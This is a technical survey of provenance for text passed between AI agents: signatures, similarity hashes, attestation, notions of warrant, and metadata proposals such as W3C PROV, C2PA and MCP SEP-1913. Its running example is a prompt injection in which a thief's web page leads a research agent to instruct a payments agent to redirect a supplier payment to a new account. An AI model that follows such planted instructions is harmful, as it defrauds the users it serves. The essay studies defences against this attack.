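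Even a quotation that only leaves words out can do harm. If a page contains "Do not pay into the account ending 4417", an agent could quote "pay into the account ending 4417" with a valid signature. Boyar and colleagues suggest that a signer could forbid partial quotation of any sentence containing a negative such as "not" or "never". They also want readers to learn that an authenticated quotation is not necessarily true.

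A sanitizable signature also allows replacement. According to *Modification tolerant signature schemes* (2022), a semi-trusted party called the sanitizer usually makes the changes. Northfield could make the research agent the sanitizer for part of its page. The agent's new wording would then carry a valid signature, but the signature would prove only that Northfield had allowed the agent to rewrite that part.

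#### Choosing which changes to allow

Ahn, Boneh and colleagues put these schemes into one framework in *Computing on Authenticated Data*. The designer chooses a rule *P* that gives 1 for a permitted change and 0 for any other. Anyone with a signature on a text *m* can derive a signature on a new text *m′* if *P*(*m*, *m′*) = 1. For quotation, *P* checks whether *m′* is a continuous piece of *m*. To cover paraphrase, *P* would have to check whether *m′* faithfully restates *m*.

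Even with a perfect judge of faithfulness, two problems would remain. One is the size of the signature. The simplest general construction in the framework has the author sign every permitted *m′* in advance. A ten-word sentence with three acceptable choices for each word has 3¹⁰, or 59,049, versions, even with the word order fixed. A second construction by Ahn and colleagues compresses these signatures into a short value, but making and checking it takes even longer.

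The other problem is that small changes add up. Both general constructions require that if *b* is a permitted version of *a*, and *c* of *b*, then *c* is also a permitted version of *a*. Continuous quotation has this property, because a piece of a piece is still a piece of the whole, but paraphrase does not. A reader might accept changing "Northfield may have changed its account" to "Northfield appears to have changed its account", and changing that to "Northfield has changed its account", yet reject the change from the first sentence to the last. A scheme that allowed both steps would give the last sentence the first author's signature.

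Ahn and colleagues also require context hiding, which means that a derived signature must reveal nothing about the original text beyond what the new text reveals. Nobody should be able to tell a derived signature from one that the author made directly. This protects privacy, for example when someone quotes from a confidential letter, but by design it also removes evidence of how the text came about. Boyar and colleagues drop the requirement because they want readers to see where words are missing.

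Such permissions can be narrow even when the changes are purely mechanical, as with image signatures. Cropping and compression have exact definitions, and separate signature schemes exist for each, but an efficient scheme that supports both remains an open problem, according to *JPEGs Just Got Snipped* (2025).

#### Computing on signed data

Homomorphic signatures can prove that a calculation on signed data was done correctly. For example, a server given signed salaries can publish their average with a signature that proves the average is correct. Early schemes supported only limited kinds of calculation. *Leveled Fully Homomorphic Signatures from Standard Lattices*, by Gorbunov, Vaikuntanathan and Wichs, extended them to any calculation whose depth, roughly the number of steps that must be done in sequence, stays below a limit fixed in advance.

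A language model is a calculation too, so in principle the research agent could run one on Northfield's signed page and derive a signature for the result. The payments agent could then check that a particular function *f*, applied to the signed page, gives this text, but not that the text came from Northfield. One possible *f* ignores the page and always returns "Update Northfield's account to the one ending 4417". A signature derived using that function would also be valid, so the payments agent has to examine *f* and decide whether to accept it.

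Verifying the signature for a function also takes at least as much work as computing the function, according to Gorbunov and colleagues, although a verifier can spread that work across many sets of data when it checks the same function on each. To check a single message, the payments agent would do at least as much work as running the research agent's model.

### Hashes that tolerate rewording

Another approach is to keep ordinary signatures but replace the hash. If a hash produced similar values for texts with similar meanings, Northfield could sign the value for its notice, and the payments agent could compare that value with the one for the paraphrase.

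One such method compares spelling. *HaloMark* (2026) adds a 64-number sketch of a text to a signed record as a defence against paraphrase. Comparing two sketches gives an estimate of the share of five-character strings that the texts have in common. Putting "Do not" in front of the message "Update Northfield's account to the one ending 4417 before paying invoice 81" reverses its meaning, but the two versions still share 71 of 78 strings, or 91%, ignoring capital letters. "Northfield has switched banks, so pay bill 81 into account 4417" is much the same request as the original but shares only 12 of 118 strings with it, or 10%, so any threshold that accepts this paraphrase also accepts the reversal.

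Other methods try to compare meaning. A model turns each text into an embedding, a long list of numbers that can be treated as an arrow. Texts with similar meanings should have arrows that point in similar directions, and the cosine similarity of two arrows is 1 when their directions are the same. *Beyond Semantic Narrowing* (2026) explains how to turn an embedding into a short hash. For each bit, the software draws a new random plane through the origin and records a 1 if the arrow is on one side and a 0 if it is on the other. Two arrows separated by an angle of θ radians differ in any given bit with probability θ/π.

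The hash therefore preserves closeness only probabilistically. At a cosine similarity of 0.96, each bit differs with probability 0.09, so two 256-bit hashes differ in about 23 places on average. The chance that they match exactly is less than one in a billion. With an ordinary digest, the payments agent would require an exact match, but here it has to accept any hash within some distance.

*Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) compares two sentences, one stating that additional funding "may be available" for certain grants and the other that it "may very well be available". Their embeddings have a cosine similarity of 0.96. Negating one sentence, so that the two contradict each other, raises the similarity to 0.98. By the formula above, the contradictory pair would differ in about 16 of 256 bits, and the agreeing pair in about 23. Any distance threshold loose enough to accept the harmless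 rewording would therefore normally accept the negation too.

Better embeddings could reduce this particular error. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) reports that common models still give "I go to school" and "I do not go to school" similar embeddings, and describes a model trained on examples of negation and hedging to separate them. But a signature must also withstand deliberate attacks. Unlike an ordinary hash, one that tolerates paraphrasing accepts many texts by design, and an attacker needs only one with a harmful difference, such as another account number.

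A more structured alternative converts each sentence to a standard representation of its meaning and signs that. *The Shape of Ownership* (2026) uses Abstract Meaning Representation, a graph in which the nodes are concepts and the links show who does what to whom. Paraphrases can share a graph. The system was built to mark a model's output, and it replaces specific names and numbers with categories, so accounts 4417 and 4418 would look alike. A version for signing payments would have to keep the names and numbers. Even then, if the parser, the program that converts sentences to graphs, misreads a sentence, the signature can be valid for a sentence with a different meaning.

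Whichever method the designers choose, they have to decide in advance which differences matter, and that depends on what the receiver will do with the text. The difference between "Northfield has a new account" and "Northfield has a new account ending 4417" matters for a payment but not for a summary of supplier news.

### Proving what the model read

A different kind of evidence would cover the rewriting itself. If the research agent's operator could prove that a particular model, given a particular context, produced this exact message, the payments agent would no longer need the research agent's own account of what it had read.

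Trusted hardware is one way to do this. *Verifiable Evidence at the MCP Boundary* (Siddique, 2026) describes processors with a protected area whose contents even the machine's operator cannot read or change. The chip can sign an attestation, a statement of exactly which code is running there. Siddique's project, cMCP, puts a gateway in the protected area and produces signed records of which tools an agent called and the gateway's policy decision on each call. cMCP doesn't yet cover the tool servers, and running models on protected graphics processors is a later goal.

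The protection can fail against someone with physical access to the machine, which an operator normally has. With that access and a device that cost less than $1,000, the TEE.fail attack extracted attestation keys from fully updated systems.

Zero-knowledge proofs could do the same job with mathematics. They let the receiver check that a computation gave a certain result without seeing the private data that went into it. *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (2026) proposes that agents attach short cryptographic proofs to their actions. The developer writes the required condition in formal logic and translates it into polynomial equations, and the agent proves that the equations hold. "The payment is below $5,000" is easy to write this way. "This model turned this context into this message" describes a much larger calculation, but it also has an exact definition. "The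 account number came from Northfield's page" has no exact definition until somebody specifies what "came from" means.

Either technology could therefore prove exposure, meaning that a source was in the model's context when it wrote the text. Suppose the context contained the user's request, Northfield's page and an old email from Northfield, and both the page and the email mentioned account 4417. A perfect proof of execution would confirm that the model had all three texts, but would not show which of them led to the instruction or whether the model would have written the same thing without the page.

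Proof of exposure can still make some origins more or less likely. If the complete context contained no web page, the payments agent can rule out that the research agent read a poisoned page before writing the message. But the user might have pasted in the thief's text, or another agent might have supplied a summary of it. The proof also doesn't verify where the context came from, so an operator could insert an invented "Northfield page" and truthfully prove that the model had read it. Ruling this out would require Northfield's own signature on the page.

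### When a signature does carry information

The derivation assumed that the software signs every message, whatever the history. A signature becomes informative about the history when the signer can observe that history and refuses to sign some messages because of it. The chain then has a second arrow, directly from the history to the signature.

The products above were 0.002 for the poisoned page and 0.009 for the user's request. Suppose a signer signs every message that a user requested but refuses to sign nine out of ten that a poisoned page prompted. The first product falls to 0.0002, and a valid signature lowers the probability of a poisoned page from 18% to about 2%. If the signer refuses every message that a poisoned page prompted, the probability falls to zero. The payments agent can use these lower probabilities only if it knows the signer's rule and trusts the signer to apply it,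 because the signature looks the same under any rule.

PCM has a signer of this kind, called an attesting signer, which runs outside the agent's control and records the agent's tool calls. The signer issues a grant of authority only if a named person has approved the exact terms, so a valid grant is evidence that an approval took place. Before signing an ordinary message, it checks that the message names the right sender, but it does not check where the ideas came from. A PCM signature on the Northfield message, with no grant or other evidence attached, would leave the probability at 18%.

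A stricter signer could refuse to sign any change of bank details from an agent that had opened a web page during the task. That would stop the Northfield message, but it would also block a user who had confirmed the new account by telephone if the research agent had looked up Northfield's delivery times first. To let this user through and still stop the thief, the signer would have to determine whether the page had contributed anything to the message.

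## What does it mean for an idea to come from a source?

A page can contribute to a message in several ways. Copying means that some of the page's words appear in the message. Exposure means that the page was in the model's context when the model wrote the message. Influence means that the model might have written something else without the page. Warrant means that the page gives the payments agent a reason to believe that the account number is right.

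Someone who looks up a train time and repeats it has seen, copied and relied on the timetable, and has good reason to trust it. These relations often hold together, and then it is clear enough what "the time came from the timetable" means. When an agent paraphrases, one relation can hold without another.

Database researchers faced a similar ambiguity long before language models. *Why and Where* (Buneman, Khanna and Tan, 2001) examines where a piece of data in a database came from and how it got there. It distinguishes two kinds of provenance for data that a query produces. "Where" provenance is the places the query extracted the data from, and "why" provenance is the source data that had some influence on the result being there.

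### Copying, exposure, influence and warrant

Copying means that a span of the source appears in the text. Anyone with both texts can check for it by comparing their bytes, which is not true of the other relations. But a match doesn't show which text came from the other. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, asked a model who plays the Joker in a Batman film and gave it five passages to answer from. The model named Heath Ledger and cited an article about him. Khan and Bhuyan then added four words of the model's answer to another passage, a plot summary of a Batman television episode, and asked again. The model gave the same answer but now cited the episode summary. This happened with 52 of 371 claims (14%) in one set of questions, and with about 3% in a set based on ordinary web pages. The episode summary shares words with the answer but neither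 produced nor supports it.

A model is exposed to a source when the source is in its context, and the software that assembles the context can record this. Exposure is a weak relation. For example, the research agent also read Northfield's return conditions, which had nothing to do with the payment.

Influence means that the text or action would have been different without the source. *Provenance as Dependency Analysis* (2007) gives a version for databases, where part of the output depends on part of the input if changing the latter may change the former. Its example is a query that averages the molecular weights of the proteins in a reaction. The average does not depend on the proteins' names, but it does depend on the identifiers that link proteins to reactions, because a wrong identifier would bring in the wrong protein.

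Whether a language model's answer counts as coming from a source can depend on what replaces the source in the test. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, replaced a date in the passages given to a model with a false one and repeated the question. If the model still gave the original date, they counted the answer as coming from memory. Of the cases they could decide, one model answered from memory in 4.6% when the false date was two to five years off and in 16.3% when it was 120 to 200 years off. Presumably the model was less likely to use an implausible date. A claim that a source influenced an answer is therefore incomplete unless it specifies what the source is being compared with.

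Warrant means that the source gives a reason to believe the claim. *ContextCite* (2024) draws a similar distinction between "contributive" sources, which cause a model to write a statement, and "corroborative" sources, which support it. *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (2023) points out that corroboration does not depend on the model, so the same documents would support the same sentence if a different model had written it. Finding a document that supports a sentence therefore does not prove that the writer used it.

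In the Northfield case, the notice and the message share only the words "Northfield's", "account" and "4417". Exposure holds because the page was in the research agent's context, and influence holds because without the notice the agent would have written only the summary that the user wanted. All of this is true whether the notice is genuine or a thief's. The warrant differs, because only a genuine notice can be traced to someone at Northfield who knows the account.

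### Where the relations disagree

| What the research agent does | Copying | Exposure | Influence | Warrant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quotes the notice about account 4417 word for word | Yes | Yes | Yes | Strong for what the page states; for the number itself, only as strong as the page |
| Translates Northfield's delivery terms from German | Only names and numbers | Yes | Yes | The same as the original's, if the translation is accurate |
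| Writes that Germany uses the euro, which the model already knew, after reading a page that mentions it | Perhaps a few words | Yes | No | Yes |
| Gives the account number after reading it on the page and in an email | Only the number | Yes, to both | Neither alone, but both together | From both, though the email adds nothing if it merely repeats the page |
| Reads a page that leads it to call the express payment tool instead of the standard one | No | Yes | Yes, on the action | None, as the page supports no claim in the message |
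| Concludes that invoice 81 is overdue from the contract, the invoice and the payment ledger | No | Yes, to all three | Yes, from each | Only from all three together |

It is hard to tell from outside when a model has drawn a claim from memory instead of from the passages it was given. Abbas and colleagues tested six open models, all small by current standards, and found that between 1.2% and 15.7% of the claims they could test came from memory even though the passages contained the answer. The four larger models cited a passage for 89% to 100% of these claims. A standard checker, which tests whether the passages support a claim, did no better than chance at distinguishing these claims from those that came from the passages. Abbas and colleagues explain that a model answering from memory cites a passage that agrees with what it has written.

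In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024), Wallat, Heuss and colleagues call a citation correct if the document supports the statement, and faithful if the model relied on the document. They found that up to 57% of citations were unfaithful. Khan and Bhuyan adapted the test to a much smaller model and got rates of 3% to 15%, so the share depends heavily on the model and on how researchers count unfaithful citations.

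#### When two sources say the same thing

Suppose the research agent read account number 4417 both on the page and in an email. If either source had been missing, the agent would have taken the number from the other. By the definition above, neither source had any influence, yet the agent would not have had the number if both had been missing. Philosophers call such an outcome overdetermined.

Long documents commonly repeat the same fact in several places. *One Fact, Many Places* (Yuan, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a report on an election in which 92% of voters saw more mudslinging than before. The figure appears in both a chart and a sentence on page 7, and again in both forms on page 34. In one standard set of test questions, about a fifth of the questions had such a copy outside the location that the set's makers had marked. Yuan and colleagues then hid parts of the documents from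 four models. Between 41% and 56% of the correct answers stayed correct when they hid the marked location but not when they hid every copy they knew of.

Hiding one copy of a fact from the model tests whether that copy was necessary for the answer, and hiding every copy tests whether the answer depended on the fact. Yuan and colleagues point out that neither test shows which copy the model read.

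Dividing credit among agents does not show which agent an idea came from. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) considers three agents that give the same perfect answer, worth 14 points. Removing any one agent does not lower the score, so a method that removes agents one at a time gives each of them zero. The Shapley value, which averages an agent's contribution over every order in which the agents could join, gives each a third of the points, or about 4.67. This equal split is fair, but it would be the same whichever agent's answer the group had used.

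Errors can also be overdetermined, meaning that they have more than one sufficient cause. *Causality and the Semantics of Provenance* (Cheney, 2010) gives a formula that divides by (*x*² − 1) × *y*. When *x* is 1 and *y* is 0, the division fails, and correcting only one input still leaves the product at zero. Someone who can change only one input at a time would conclude that neither caused the failure. A thief could exploit this by planting the same account number in two places, so that neither looks responsible when an investigator removes it.

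#### Influence that leaves no words

A page can change which tool an agent chooses without any of the page's content appearing in the agent's text. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) distinguishes content that passes from a source into an agent's later text, even in altered form, from "implicit control influence", where the source changes a decision. For example, if Northfield's page mentions that late payments incur a fee, the research agent might request an express payment without mentioning the fee. A search for copied or paraphrased text would find nothing, because the page affected only the agent's choice of tool.

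### Why passing a claim along does not strengthen it

Warrant has a structure, as the overdue invoice shows. The contract allows 30 days, the invoice is dated 1 November, and on 4 December the ledger shows no payment. No document states the conclusion, but anyone who has all three can work it out. In their paper on semantic laundering, Romanchuk and Bondar define warrant in this way. A proposition *P* has warrant if a chain of justification links it to observations through acceptable rules of inference:

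```text
warrant(P) = ⟨O, I⟩
```

*O* is the set of observations and *I* is the set of rules, including mathematical derivations and verified algorithms. For the overdue invoice, *O* contains the three records and *I* contains the arithmetic of dates. A step adds warrant only if it enlarges *O* or *I*. Laundering occurs when a claim's standing rises while *O* and *I* stay the same.

Romanchuk and Bondar sort tools by what they can contribute. An observer, such as a database query or a sensor, reports the state of the world. A computation, such as sorting, transforms observations by fixed rules. A generator, such as a language model, produces new propositions, which the system should not count as observations. Many agent frameworks treat every tool result as an observation. Suppose the research agent asks a second model, packaged as a "supplier risk expert", whether account 4417 looks right,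 and the model replies that it does. If the second model has checked nothing, *O* and *I* are unchanged. A more capable model would not change them either, unless it had new evidence.

A claim therefore gains no warrant just by passing from one tool or agent to another. This follows from the definitions, and Romanchuk and Bondar report no experiments showing how often real systems assume otherwise.

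A signature adds the observation that the holder of the research agent's key signed these bytes. This strongly supports the claim that the research agent sent the message. To conclude that Northfield's account ends in 4417, the payments agent also needs a rule for inferring what is true from what the research agent sends.

Burrows, Abadi and Needham, in *A Logic of Authentication*, made the missing rule explicit in 1990. Their logic describes what each party in a security protocol may believe, and it gets from a key to a fact in three steps:

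1. If *P* knows *Q*'s public key and sees *X* under the matching secret key, *P* may believe that *Q* said *X*.
2. If *P* also believes that *X* is fresh, meaning that nobody sent it before the current exchange, *P* may believe that *Q* believes *X*.
3. If *P* also believes that *Q* has jurisdiction over *X*, meaning that *Q* is an authority on the matter, *P* may believe *X*.

The signature provides the first step and a nonce can provide the second. But Burrows and colleagues require each party to believe the statements it sends, and software that signs whatever a model writes cannot guarantee this. The third step depends on an assumption that someone has to add to the protocol, such as that a key server makes good keys. The company might reasonably treat the research agent as an authority on the contents of a web page, but it has no reason to trust the agent about Northfield's bank account.

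### When a sender's word is evidence

One could object that people learn most of what they know by being told. If the research agent has been right about suppliers 99 times out of 100, its word is surely a reason to believe its next claim, and the signature shows that the agent sent it.

This is correct, and Romanchuk and Bondar's definition of warrant allows it, because a track record is a set of observations. Their sample code, which rates everything a generator produces as weak, is stricter than the definition requires. But the added warrant comes from the track record, and the signature only lets the payments agent connect this message to that record.

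*Epistemological Problems of Testimony*, an encyclopedia entry, describes two competing views of when a listener may believe a speaker. Reductionists require positive reasons to think the speaker reliable, while non-reductionists allow belief unless the listener has a reason to doubt what was said. The payments agent has such a reason, since it can know that the research agent reads pages by strangers and may follow instructions hidden in them. So on either view, the payments agent needs more than a valid signature before it believes the message.

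The entry also discusses a teacher who rejects evolution but teaches it accurately from a good textbook. Some philosophers argue that her pupils gain knowledge even though she doesn't believe it herself. If they are right, it may not matter whether a language model believes anything, as long as it reliably passes on what good sources say.

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, works out when a second voice adds evidence to a first. Applied to Northfield, the condition is:

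```text
P(agent repeats it | page states it, true) > P(agent repeats it | page states it, false)
```

Suppose nine in ten notices like Northfield's are genuine, so the odds in favour of the new number are 9 to 1. If the research agent passes on 80% of such notices whether they are true or false, its message leaves the odds at 9 to 1. Goldman calls such a speaker a "non-discriminating reflector". Now suppose the agent first checks each number against a registry of company accounts, and so passes on 80% of the true notices but only 8% of the false ones. Its message then multiplies the odds by ten, to 90 to 1, or a probability of about 99%, though its signature is equally valid in both cases.

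A receiver that has not seen the page can still learn from a reflector's message, but the message is no better evidence than the page itself. A sender's endorsement adds evidence only if the sender can notice that a claim is false when the source alone would not reveal it, and the receiver has reason to believe the sender can do this. A good record on delivery times does not show that the sender can detect false bank details. A good record on ordinary pages is also only weak evidence that the sender can detect false claims in a page that a thief has written to deceive it.

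An agent's report about itself needs similar care. *Who Put the I in AI?* (Šekrst, 2026) applies two conditions from the philosophy of testimony to models' statements about their own minds: reference and causation. Models usually deny being conscious, and Šekrst found that the wording of this denial was almost absent from the bulk of their training text but common in the example dialogues used later in training. A model might likewise end its messages with "Source: user's request" because its training examples ended that way. The line would then be no evidence of where the content came from, even if it were true.

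### Which relation the receiver needs

To judge whether an instruction is authorised, the payments agent needs to know what influenced it. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) proposes that every action should be causally attributable to an instruction from an authenticated user. A user can also delegate, for example by telling the agent to follow a recipe, which authorises the recipe's steps. But the user here asked for a summary and delegated nothing to Northfield's page. The instruction to change the account exists only because of that page, so it would be unauthorised even if the number were right.

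Influence alone does not establish that an idea came from a source, though. Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *Influence Is Not Authority*, give the example of a user who asks an agent to send money to Alice without giving her account number. The agent looks it up with a banking tool, and the result has to influence the transfer, but the user still chose the recipient.

Ahad and colleagues built 24 cases in which only the source of one required value changed, from the user's request to a legitimate tool. The action and the user's permission stayed the same. They scored how much support the action had from the user and how much from outside text, which some defences use to detect attacks. In all 24 cases, the harmless change made the action look more like an attack. On average, it moved the score further than replacing the approved recipient with one the user had never approved.

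The payments agent therefore has to check each part of the instruction separately: what led to the payment, who chose the recipient, where the account number came from, and whether the user had left that part open. *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection* (Liao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) labels evidence this way, separately for the choice of tool and for each value passed to it, because evidence can be relevant to a decision without having the authority to determine it. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* similarly distinguishes permission to store information from permission to let it influence a later action. The payments agent could keep the message as a note that a new account number is in circulation, without letting it change a payment.

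The payments agent needs warrant to judge whether a claim is true, and it can get this without knowing what the research agent read. If Northfield confirms the number by telephone, the number is good, whatever prompted the message. Knowing the influences still helps, because it can show which sources to check and whether two apparently independent confirmations go back to the same page.

The Northfield message combines a claim about an account with an instruction to update a record and pay. A telephone call can establish whether the claim is true, but not whether anyone authorized to request the change did so. To determine that, the payments agent has to find out what led the research agent to write the message.

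## What provenance metadata has been proposed for derived text?

The research agent could tell the payments agent what led to its message by attaching provenance metadata, which are structured fields that record a text's sources or how it was made. Two general standards for this, W3C PROV and C2PA, are older than the agent protocols. Newer proposals add fields to MCP messages, label individual claims in a model's output, or link signed A2A artifacts into a chain. These schemes differ in what they attach to and in what they record about a source, which may be only that the agent had it open.

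### W3C PROV

PROV is a vocabulary for describing where things came from. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets standards for the web, published it in 2013. PROV describes entities, such as a web page or a message, activities, such as writing a summary, and agents, meaning whoever is responsible for an activity. In PROV's text notation, the Northfield message could carry these statements (a dash stands for a detail left out, such as the time):

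```text
entity(page)
entity(message)
activity(writing)
agent(research-agent)
wasAssociatedWith(writing, research-agent, -)
used(writing, page, -)
wasGeneratedBy(message, writing, -)
wasDerivedFrom(message, page)
```

The last line is a separate claim. PROV does not allow it to be inferred from the two lines above it, because an activity can use a page and produce something that isn't based on that page. `used` is therefore close to exposure and `wasDerivedFrom` is close to influence, although PROV gives no test for whether a derivation took place. PROV also defines narrower kinds of derivation. A quotation repeats some or all of the source, which is copying. A primary source comes from someone with direct knowledge of the topic, which bears on warrant.

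The statements refer to the page and the message by identifier, so they stay readable however much the wording changes. But someone has to write a new statement for each rewrite. PROV lets the writer group statements into a bundle and record who made the bundle, so a receiver can at least tell whose account it is reading.

*ContextNest* (2026) describes a system for managing the documents that agents read. It notes that work on provenance in AI has mostly dealt with training data, and focuses instead on which documents informed a particular interaction, who wrote them and whether anyone has tampered with them since. PROV can represent this information but does not produce it.

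### C2PA manifests

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose members include Adobe, Microsoft and the BBC, publishes a standard for attaching a signed history to a media file. This history, called a manifest, contains assertions about how the file was made or edited, a hash of the file's content, and the signature of whoever produced the manifest.

A manifest can list other files as ingredients and record how each one relates to the new file. `parentOf` marks the file that someone edited, `componentOf` marks a file placed inside a larger work, and `inputTo` marks material fed into a process such as an AI model. If an ingredient has its own manifest, the new manifest can include that manifest, so a viewer can follow the history back several steps.

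Plain text has no obvious place to store a manifest, so C2PA adds it to the text as invisible characters. Unicode has 256 variation selectors, which normally adjust the look of the character before them, so each can stand for one of the 256 possible values of a byte. Software that supports the method can decode the manifest and check the visible text against the hash.

If someone retypes the text or a website strips unusual characters from it, the copy loses the invisible characters and has no manifest. If someone changes the wording but keeps the invisible characters, the hash no longer matches and the check fails. An agent that paraphrases Northfield's notice writes new text, so the notice's manifest is normally lost.

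C2PA also allows a "soft binding", a watermark or fingerprint that software can use to look up a lost manifest. For a paraphrase, the fingerprint would have to match when the wording changes but not when an account number changes. The similarity hashes described earlier could not do this reliably.

The research agent's software could instead make a new manifest for its message and list Northfield's page as an `inputTo` ingredient. The payments agent could then confirm which version of the page the research agent meant. But the listing would mainly be a claim that the page was an input to the process. It would not show whether the instruction followed from the page.

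### MCP's tool annotations

MCP already has a few labels, but they describe tools rather than text. Since March 2025, a server has been able to mark a tool with a display title and four hints: whether it only reads data, whether its changes are destructive, whether repeating a call is harmless, and whether it interacts with outside parties. The last, `openWorldHint`, is the most relevant to content origin. A server would set it to true for a tool that fetches web pages, to indicate to the client that the results may contain text by strangers.

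If the server leaves the hints out, the client should assume the worst, for example that the tool is destructive and open-world. *MCP Tool Annotations* (Dumbris, 2026) explains that these defaults were meant to encourage developers to annotate their tools, but that most have not. Many clients ignore annotations, so server developers have little reason to write them, and client developers then see few annotations worth supporting.

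A hint on a tool is the same for every page the tool fetches, including Northfield's, and it does not stay attached to the text in the research agent's message.

### SEP-1913: labels on results and requests

SEP-1913, *Trust and Sensitivity Annotations*, would label the data itself. A SEP, or Specification Enhancement Proposal, is the formal way to change MCP. Sam Morrow of GitHub and Robert Reichel of OpenAI wrote this one after their companies found gaps in MCP while using it in production.

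Morrow, who posts as SamMorrowDrums (2025), in *SEP-1862*, linked the proposal to the discussion of a related one that would let clients ask about a tool's annotations before calling it. His summary lists five fields for a tool's result:

- `sensitiveHint` gives the sensitivity of the data. The developer gyorgy, in *MCP annotations are a UX layer, not a security layer*, lists its values as low, medium and high.
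- `privateHint` marks private data.
- `openWorldHint` marks data from outside, as the existing hint does for tools.
- `maliciousActivityHint` flags possible malicious activity.
- `attribution` names where the data came from.

Servers could also label each item in a result separately, such as each hit in a search. The agent's next request would also carry annotations, so that the labels reach the tool that receives the data.

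Dumbris describes three rules for how the labels change in between. Sensitivity can rise during a session but never fall. True-or-false flags combine by union, so a flag is true if it was true for any source. Attribution accumulates, so each new source is added to the list and none is removed.

Suppose the research agent reads Northfield's page and then the company's own contract with Northfield, which sits on a private document server. The labels would combine like this:

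| Field | Northfield's page | The contract | The agent's message |
|---|---|---|---|
| `sensitiveHint` | low | medium | medium |
| `privateHint` | false | true | true |
| `openWorldHint` | true | false | true |
| `maliciousActivityHint` | false | false | false |
| `attribution` | the page | the contract | both |

The message to the payments agent would then carry metadata along these lines. The field names are from SEP-1913, while the layout and the form of the addresses are illustrative, since a draft can still change:

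```json
{
  "sensitiveHint": "medium",
  "privateHint": true,
  "openWorldHint": true,
  "maliciousActivityHint": false,
  "attribution": [
    "https://northfield.example/terms",
    "docs://contracts/northfield"
  ]
}
```

This metadata would help the payments agent because it includes the name of a web page, of which there is no trace in the message itself. A cautious rule, such as refusing to change bank details when `openWorldHint` is true, would stop the thief.

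The labels survive a rewrite because they are attached to the session rather than the wording. The research agent could translate the notice into German or reduce it to four digits, and the labels would stay the same. If the payments agent then restated the instruction to a bank's agent, both addresses would go with it, as long as every agent along the way followed the rules.

For the same reason, the labels record only which documents the agent was exposed to. The metadata would be the same even if Northfield's page had contributed nothing to the message. This is a bigger problem in long sessions, because after forty documents the list has forty entries and no indication of which document supplied the account number.

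Union also works only for flags where true means danger. Another MCP proposal would add a `trustedHint` flag. Under union, one trusted document would mark the whole session as trusted, so a flag like this would have to be true for every source before it could be true for the session.

#### Where the proposal stands

SEP-1913 has been in development for more than a year and remains a draft. Model Context Protocol's *Tool Annotations Charter*, from April 2026, sets up a group to study SEP-1913 and other proposals about tool annotations, but the group can only make recommendations. The charter leaves open whether tool responses should carry annotations at all, and SEP-1913 depends on the answer being yes.

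A draft Model Context Protocol proposal has a sponsor but still needs a review and a decision. After that, it needs specification text, a reference implementation and a conformance test before it becomes final. SEP-1913 is not in the protocol's published index of accepted and final proposals, which has entries up to October 2026.

In *added initial scaffolding files with python ref SDK*, the GitHub user kapil8811 submitted a Python implementation that combines annotations across a series of tool calls and checks them against policies. Its examples include a clinic's server with eight annotated tools and a team of agents that must not leak data. Its labels go beyond the five fields, with categories such as medical, financial and login data. The leading examples focus on preventing leaks of private data, which depends more on `privateHint` than on an accurate list of sources.

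#### Labels in a field that already exists

MCP messages have a `_meta` field for extra information, and a server and client that agree on a format can use it now without waiting for the standard. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* describes prototypes, built with GitHub, that put two labels in this field. One records integrity, such as trusted or untrusted, and the other records who may read the data.

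Each label applies to a chosen part of the message. In Microsoft's example of an agent posting to a chat channel, the request as a whole is untrusted but the text of the post is trusted, and only two named accounts may read that text. SEP-1913's annotations on the Northfield request would cover the whole message, while this format could give the account number its own label if the software had grounds for one. The labels don't name a source, so the payments agent would receive an "untrusted" label but no indication of which page to check.

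GitHub's MCP server can attach such labels to what it returns, for example marking text from public repositories as public and untrusted. GitHub's command-line assistant has experimental support for the labels. Microsoft plans to work with the MCP community on a proposal to standardise the format.

### Morrison's labels for single claims

A list of sources for a whole message leaves the receiver to guess which source supports which claim. In *Substrate-Provenance Annotation Grammar for Large-Language-Model Output*, Morrison (2026) proposes labelling each assertion separately. "Substrate" here means an outside source of facts that the model cannot write to when consulting it and that the receiver can observe independently.

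A label has up to four parts: the span of text it applies to, the class of source, an optional identifier for the particular observation, and an optional time. The class must come from a closed list. Version 1.0 has seven kinds of source:

- the history of a code repository
- a text search over files
- the contents of a file
- a file's modification time
- a reply from an MCP service
- the number of subscribers to a data stream
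- the identity that an operating system reports for a program on the same machine

An eighth value, `unverified-inference`, means none of these supports the claim. Morrison presents it as a full alternative to asserting or denying a claim, to be used instead of hedges such as "I believe", which a model can learn to produce without checking anything. Another label, `decayed-to-uncertainty`, means the model did check but the observation is now too old.

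The list of source classes is closed so that a model cannot invent one that always agrees with it. A receiver must treat any unknown class as `unverified-inference`.

The Northfield message is awkward for this scheme because it is an instruction. Morrison defines an assertion as something that can be true or false, and "Update Northfield's account" is neither. The research agent would have to state the claim behind the instruction and label that:

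```json
{
  "assertion": "Northfield's account ends in 4417",
  "provenance": {
    "substrate_class": "substrate.mcp.brief",
    "observation_id": "sha256:9c1e...",
    "ts": "2026-12-04T09:28:00Z"
  }
}
```

`substrate.mcp.brief` is the class for replies from MCP services, and it applies here only if the agent fetched the page through one. The vocabulary has no class for an ordinary web request. In that case the honest label would be:

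```json
{
  "assertion": "Northfield's account ends in 4417",
  "provenance": {"substrate_class": "unverified-inference"}
}
```

An account number that the model invented would get the same label. So would a number that the agent had looked up and found to be wrong, because no source supported it. In the introduction, Morrison treats a claim made from training alone and a claim made despite contrary evidence as cases that receivers need to tell apart, but the vocabulary gives both the same value.

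A label is closest to a statement of warrant. It names a source that agreed with the claim when the model made it, so the payments agent can check the label against that source without knowing what happened inside the research agent. But the model may have got the claim from somewhere else, so the label does not identify who prompted the instruction.

Each label applies to a particular stretch of text, so it does not carry over automatically when another agent rewords the claim. That agent has to attach its own label. It could pass on the old observation identifier, but the draft does not require this.

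#### Counting sources

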